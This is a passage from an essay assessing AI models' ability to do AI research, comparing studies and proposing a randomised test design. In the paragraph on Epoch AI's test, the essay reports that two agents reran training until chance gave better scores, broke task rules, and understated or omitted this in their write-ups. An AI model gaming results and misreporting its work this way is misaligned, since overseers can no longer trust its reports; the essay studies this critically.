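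Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the directions a field is pursuing but not the concrete approaches. This fits their evidence about broad topics better than their evidence about specific problems. In one area, agents that could read each other's proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods that researchers worked on, but only about half of the combinations. In machine learning systems, however, proposals from the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the problem of fewer than 2% of the 2026 papers, whereas 28% of those papers shared a problem with another one. The model fell even further behind on approaches.

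A proposal that matches no paper may still be good, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. The papers show what researchers chose to do, which also depends on fashion and career demands. A brilliant proposal that nobody else had thought of would score zero. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals an average overall rating of only 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer but received the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. Perhaps vague proposals match more papers because they contain fewer details that could differ.

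Those ratings come from 11 reviewers, who judged 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which were which. Half of the proposals matched a 2026 paper in at least some respects, and half matched none:

| Average score out of 100 | 2026 papers | Proposals with a match | Proposals without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
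| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. The evidence for this is thin, because unmatched proposals got almost the same overall rating as matched ones, and the gap in expected success was about a third of a point on the reviewers' five-point scale.

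The gap between proposals and papers is larger but harder to interpret. Reviewers read each document's abstract, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked. The papers also come only from projects that somebody finished, while the proposals include ideas that a researcher might have dropped after a week. The reviewers weren't really blind either, since they labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers. It would be fairer to compare the models' proposals with proposals that researchers wrote before doing the work.

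The automatic matching adds some uncertainty. On 40 pairs of summaries, the model that did the matching agreed with the majority of three people 87.5% of the time about problems and approaches, but only 70% about motivations. The team chose those pairs so that about half matched. Among ordinary pairs, real matches are so rare that even a few false matches would noticeably change the scores.

### Better next steps

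Researchers make many smaller decisions each day, and logs of their work with AI agents record a lot of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test based on sessions from January to March 2026 in which the company's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour that did not help. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

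Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%.

A model can win more than half the time without being better than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. Suppose an equally good researcher and model each independently pick a good next step 80% of the time, and the judge chooses at random when both steps are good or both are bad. If you look only at the moments when the researcher picked badly, the model wins the 80% of comparisons where it picked well and half of the remaining 20%, for a total of 90%.

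| Moments included | Wins for an equally good model in this example | Wins in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher chose badly | 90% | 64% (Mythos Preview) |
| Researcher chose well | 40% | About 20% |
| All moments | 50% | Not measured |

The actual model did worse than the imaginary one in both rows. This doesn't quite show that it was worse than the researchers, since its mistakes and theirs were probably not independent. Evidence that misled the researcher would often mislead the model too, reducing its wins on the detours. But the figure for good moves, which Anthropic reports in a footnote about 127 further moments, is at least as important as the headline figure. If every moment were either a detour or a good move, a model that won 64% of the time on detours and 20% on good moves would come out ahead overall only if more than two thirds of the researchers' moves were detours.

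Anthropic uses the researchers' choices as a fixed baseline for comparing models, and says the test is not a like-for-like comparison with people. The selection of moments matters much less when comparing models, because every model was tested on the same 129. The rise from 51% to 64% is about twice the variation you would expect from chance, so the newer model probably made better suggestions, or at least ones the judge rated higher.

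The judge was also a Claude model, and it may have preferred steps like those it would have written itself. Anthropic included the 127 good moves partly to check for this, and the low figure shows that the judge did not simply favour Claude. But on those moves the judge could see that the researcher's step had led somewhere useful, so the answer was fairly obvious. A mild preference for Claude's style would affect the detours more, because nobody had tried the model's suggestion and the judge had to predict what would have happened.

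Knowing the outcome can also bias the judge. If the crash turned out to come from a faulty setting, the judge will tend to reward any suggestion to check the settings, even if nothing at the time pointed to them, and could score it above a sensible step that would have ruled out a more likely cause. Lucky guesses should partly cancel out over many moments, but a model could also learn to suggest whatever usually turns out to be the cause, which is useful in debugging but less so in research on something new.

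### Results of whole projects

A reviewer can quickly judge whether a research proposal sounds new, but has to guess whether it will work until someone carries it out. According to Zhong and colleagues, reviewers in experiments by Chenglei Si and others initially preferred a language model's research ideas to those of human researchers, but the model's lead narrowed once people had carried the ideas out. A model trained on many successful papers may produce ideas that sound new more easily than ideas that work in an experiment, so an evaluation that stops at the proposal will tend to overrate the model.

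Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI that covers research from idea to result. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. It used a recent human invention for comparison, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised training chips and no internet access.

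On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO did. But it slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods after equal amounts of time and excluded gains from breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Sol's method also seemed to be mostly a copy of existing ones. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents reported better results than they had earned. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol did not mention them. Scoring the agents on their own reports would therefore have overestimated them.

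Models can also fail when they already know a good idea, by executing it poorly or abandoning it too early. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out before Epoch had finished, had apparently memorised details of the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

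SDPO is also a very demanding standard. Epoch chose it because it had worked, and researchers presumably try many methods that fail for each one that succeeds. Nobody gave a group of ordinary researchers the same task and 3,000 hours, and most of them might have failed too. The test shows that these agents could not match one human success, but not how they compare with a typical human attempt.

Kirgis and colleagues avoided the need for a single measure of success by having the researchers who wrote each original paper, and so knew the question well, grade the agent's version as they would a conference submission. The two unpublished questions were about the personas that language models adopt and about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. On a scale from 1 to 6, one version got a 2 and the other a 1.

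The authors found that the agents' starting hypotheses were similar to their own early ideas, and the literature reviews impressed them. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. But the authors reported that the agents were bad at deciding what evidence would settle the question and when to give up a hypothesis. The agents also struggled to tell serious criticisms from small ones. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the authors, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

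Authors who grade another answer to their own research question may prefer the approach they took, and these authors knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that blind review has worse problems. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only those accepted. The scores here are so low that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, though it could matter a good deal for a borderline paper.

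The study's larger limitation is that it covered only two questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, says the team will keep running such evaluations regularly. Twelve collaborators predicted the results beforehand. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance, and nearly all of them wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Even people who study AI agents for a living can't reliably judge which parts of research the agents can do.

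### Why the results differ

These tests differ in the skill they require, in how soon the model finds out whether it is doing well, and in whom they compare it with:

| Task | Feedback available to the model | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make training code run faster (Anthropic) | Running time after every attempt | A skilled researcher's four to eight hours | 52 times faster, against 4 times |
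| Suggest the next step (Anthropic) | None | Moves known to be bad, or known to be good | Won 64%, or about 20% |
| Pick the better proposal (Baig and colleagues) | None | Other researchers | 60%, against 77% |
| Propose new research (Zhong and colleagues) | None | What the field published | 18% of the human level on ideas |
| Invent a training method (Owen and Bye) | A score after each experiment | A published success | 15% of the improvement |
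| Answer an open research question (Kirgis and colleagues) | Opinions from AI reviewers | The standard of a top conference | Both papers rejected |

Models do best when they can check each attempt immediately. In Anthropic's speed test, which it repeats with each new model, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, but the models did improve on the same task. A model needs little taste for this task, because it can try an idea, time the code and discard what doesn't help.

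A longer project is not necessarily harder if it comes with a score. Anthropic also gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Over a combined 800 hours, the agents designed all the experiments and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. However, people had picked the agents' problem and decided how to score it. The agents' result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, so they may have partly learned what worked in that set-up.

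Epoch's agents also had a score and plenty of time, but they failed. One difference is that the agents working on supervision had to beat what two people managed in a week, while Epoch's had to match an invention already good enough to publish. Another is how much luck affects the score. When small improvements are hard to distinguish from random variation, an agent can waste its experiments trying to get a lucky result. The tasks themselves also differed, so nobody can say how much each of these factors mattered.

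The choice of comparison has the clearest effect in Anthropic's test of next steps, where the models' success rate fell from as much as 64% to about 20% when they were compared with the researchers' good moves instead of their bad ones. Comparing a model with known mistakes overstates its ability, while comparing it with known successes, as in most of the whole-project results, understates it.

Even after allowing for this, models seem better at some skills than others. The judgements of Kirgis's graders and the broad topics in Zhong and colleagues' data suggest that models can find directions similar to those researchers would consider. They seem weaker at turning a direction into a specific plan and at interpreting the results. Several tests also indicate that they drop promising ideas too early. It is less certain whether they are good at choosing a direction, because in nearly every test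 a person had already supplied the area or the question, and a direction can resemble those of other researchers without being a good choice.

### A fairer test

A better test would choose its decisions before anyone knows how they will turn out. Suppose several machine learning groups agree to take part. The test could run like this:

1. Software interrupts each researcher at random times and saves everything they can see. Nobody picks the moments afterwards, so good, bad and unremarkable decisions all appear at their natural rate.
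2. The researcher writes down two or more reasonable next steps and chooses one. A second expert and the AI models choose from the same list, using the same saved information. They all give a probability of success, and the organisers lock the answers.
3. When the researcher and the model disagree, the organisers toss a coin to decide which step someone will carry out. This prevents the team from learning only about the options that people preferred.
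4. The organisers decide in advance what will count as success, such as an improvement that holds up in five fresh training runs. They measure it themselves and do not rely on a write-up by the person or agent that did the work.
5. They compare the model with the researcher, the second expert, a random choice, and simple rules such as "always continue".

Locking the answers also solves the problem Epoch had with newer models that already knew the SDPO paper, because no model can have read about a result that does not exist yet. The coin toss replaces the judge in Anthropic's test, who had to imagine how the model's suggestion would have turned out.

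A fixed list of options would not test whether a model can think of a good step that nobody else has considered. The organisers could let each participant add one suggestion to the list before anyone chooses. An editor would need to rewrite the suggestions in a single style, since reviewers are good at recognising AI-written text.

The test would have to be large. Suppose that when the researcher and the model disagree, the researcher's choice succeeds 60% of the time and the model's 50%. Detecting this difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 770 disagreements, with a coin flip selecting the researcher's choice in half of them and the model's in the other half. If they disagree about 40% of decisions, the groups would have to record roughly 1,900 decisions. Carrying out both options would halve the number of disagreements needed, but not the number of experiments. Even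 distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses takes about 190 pairs, twice as many as Baig and colleagues had.

Several machine learning groups could probably run this test within a year for quick decisions, such as what to check after an odd result. It would take much too long for choosing research problems. For those, researchers and models could commit to their choices now, and the organisers could fund a random sample from the whole list, including problems that every expert turned down. The models would be long out of date by the time the results came in. But if the organisers also collected expert ratings and predicted citations for every problem at the start, they could then check which of these quick measures were related to how the research turned out.
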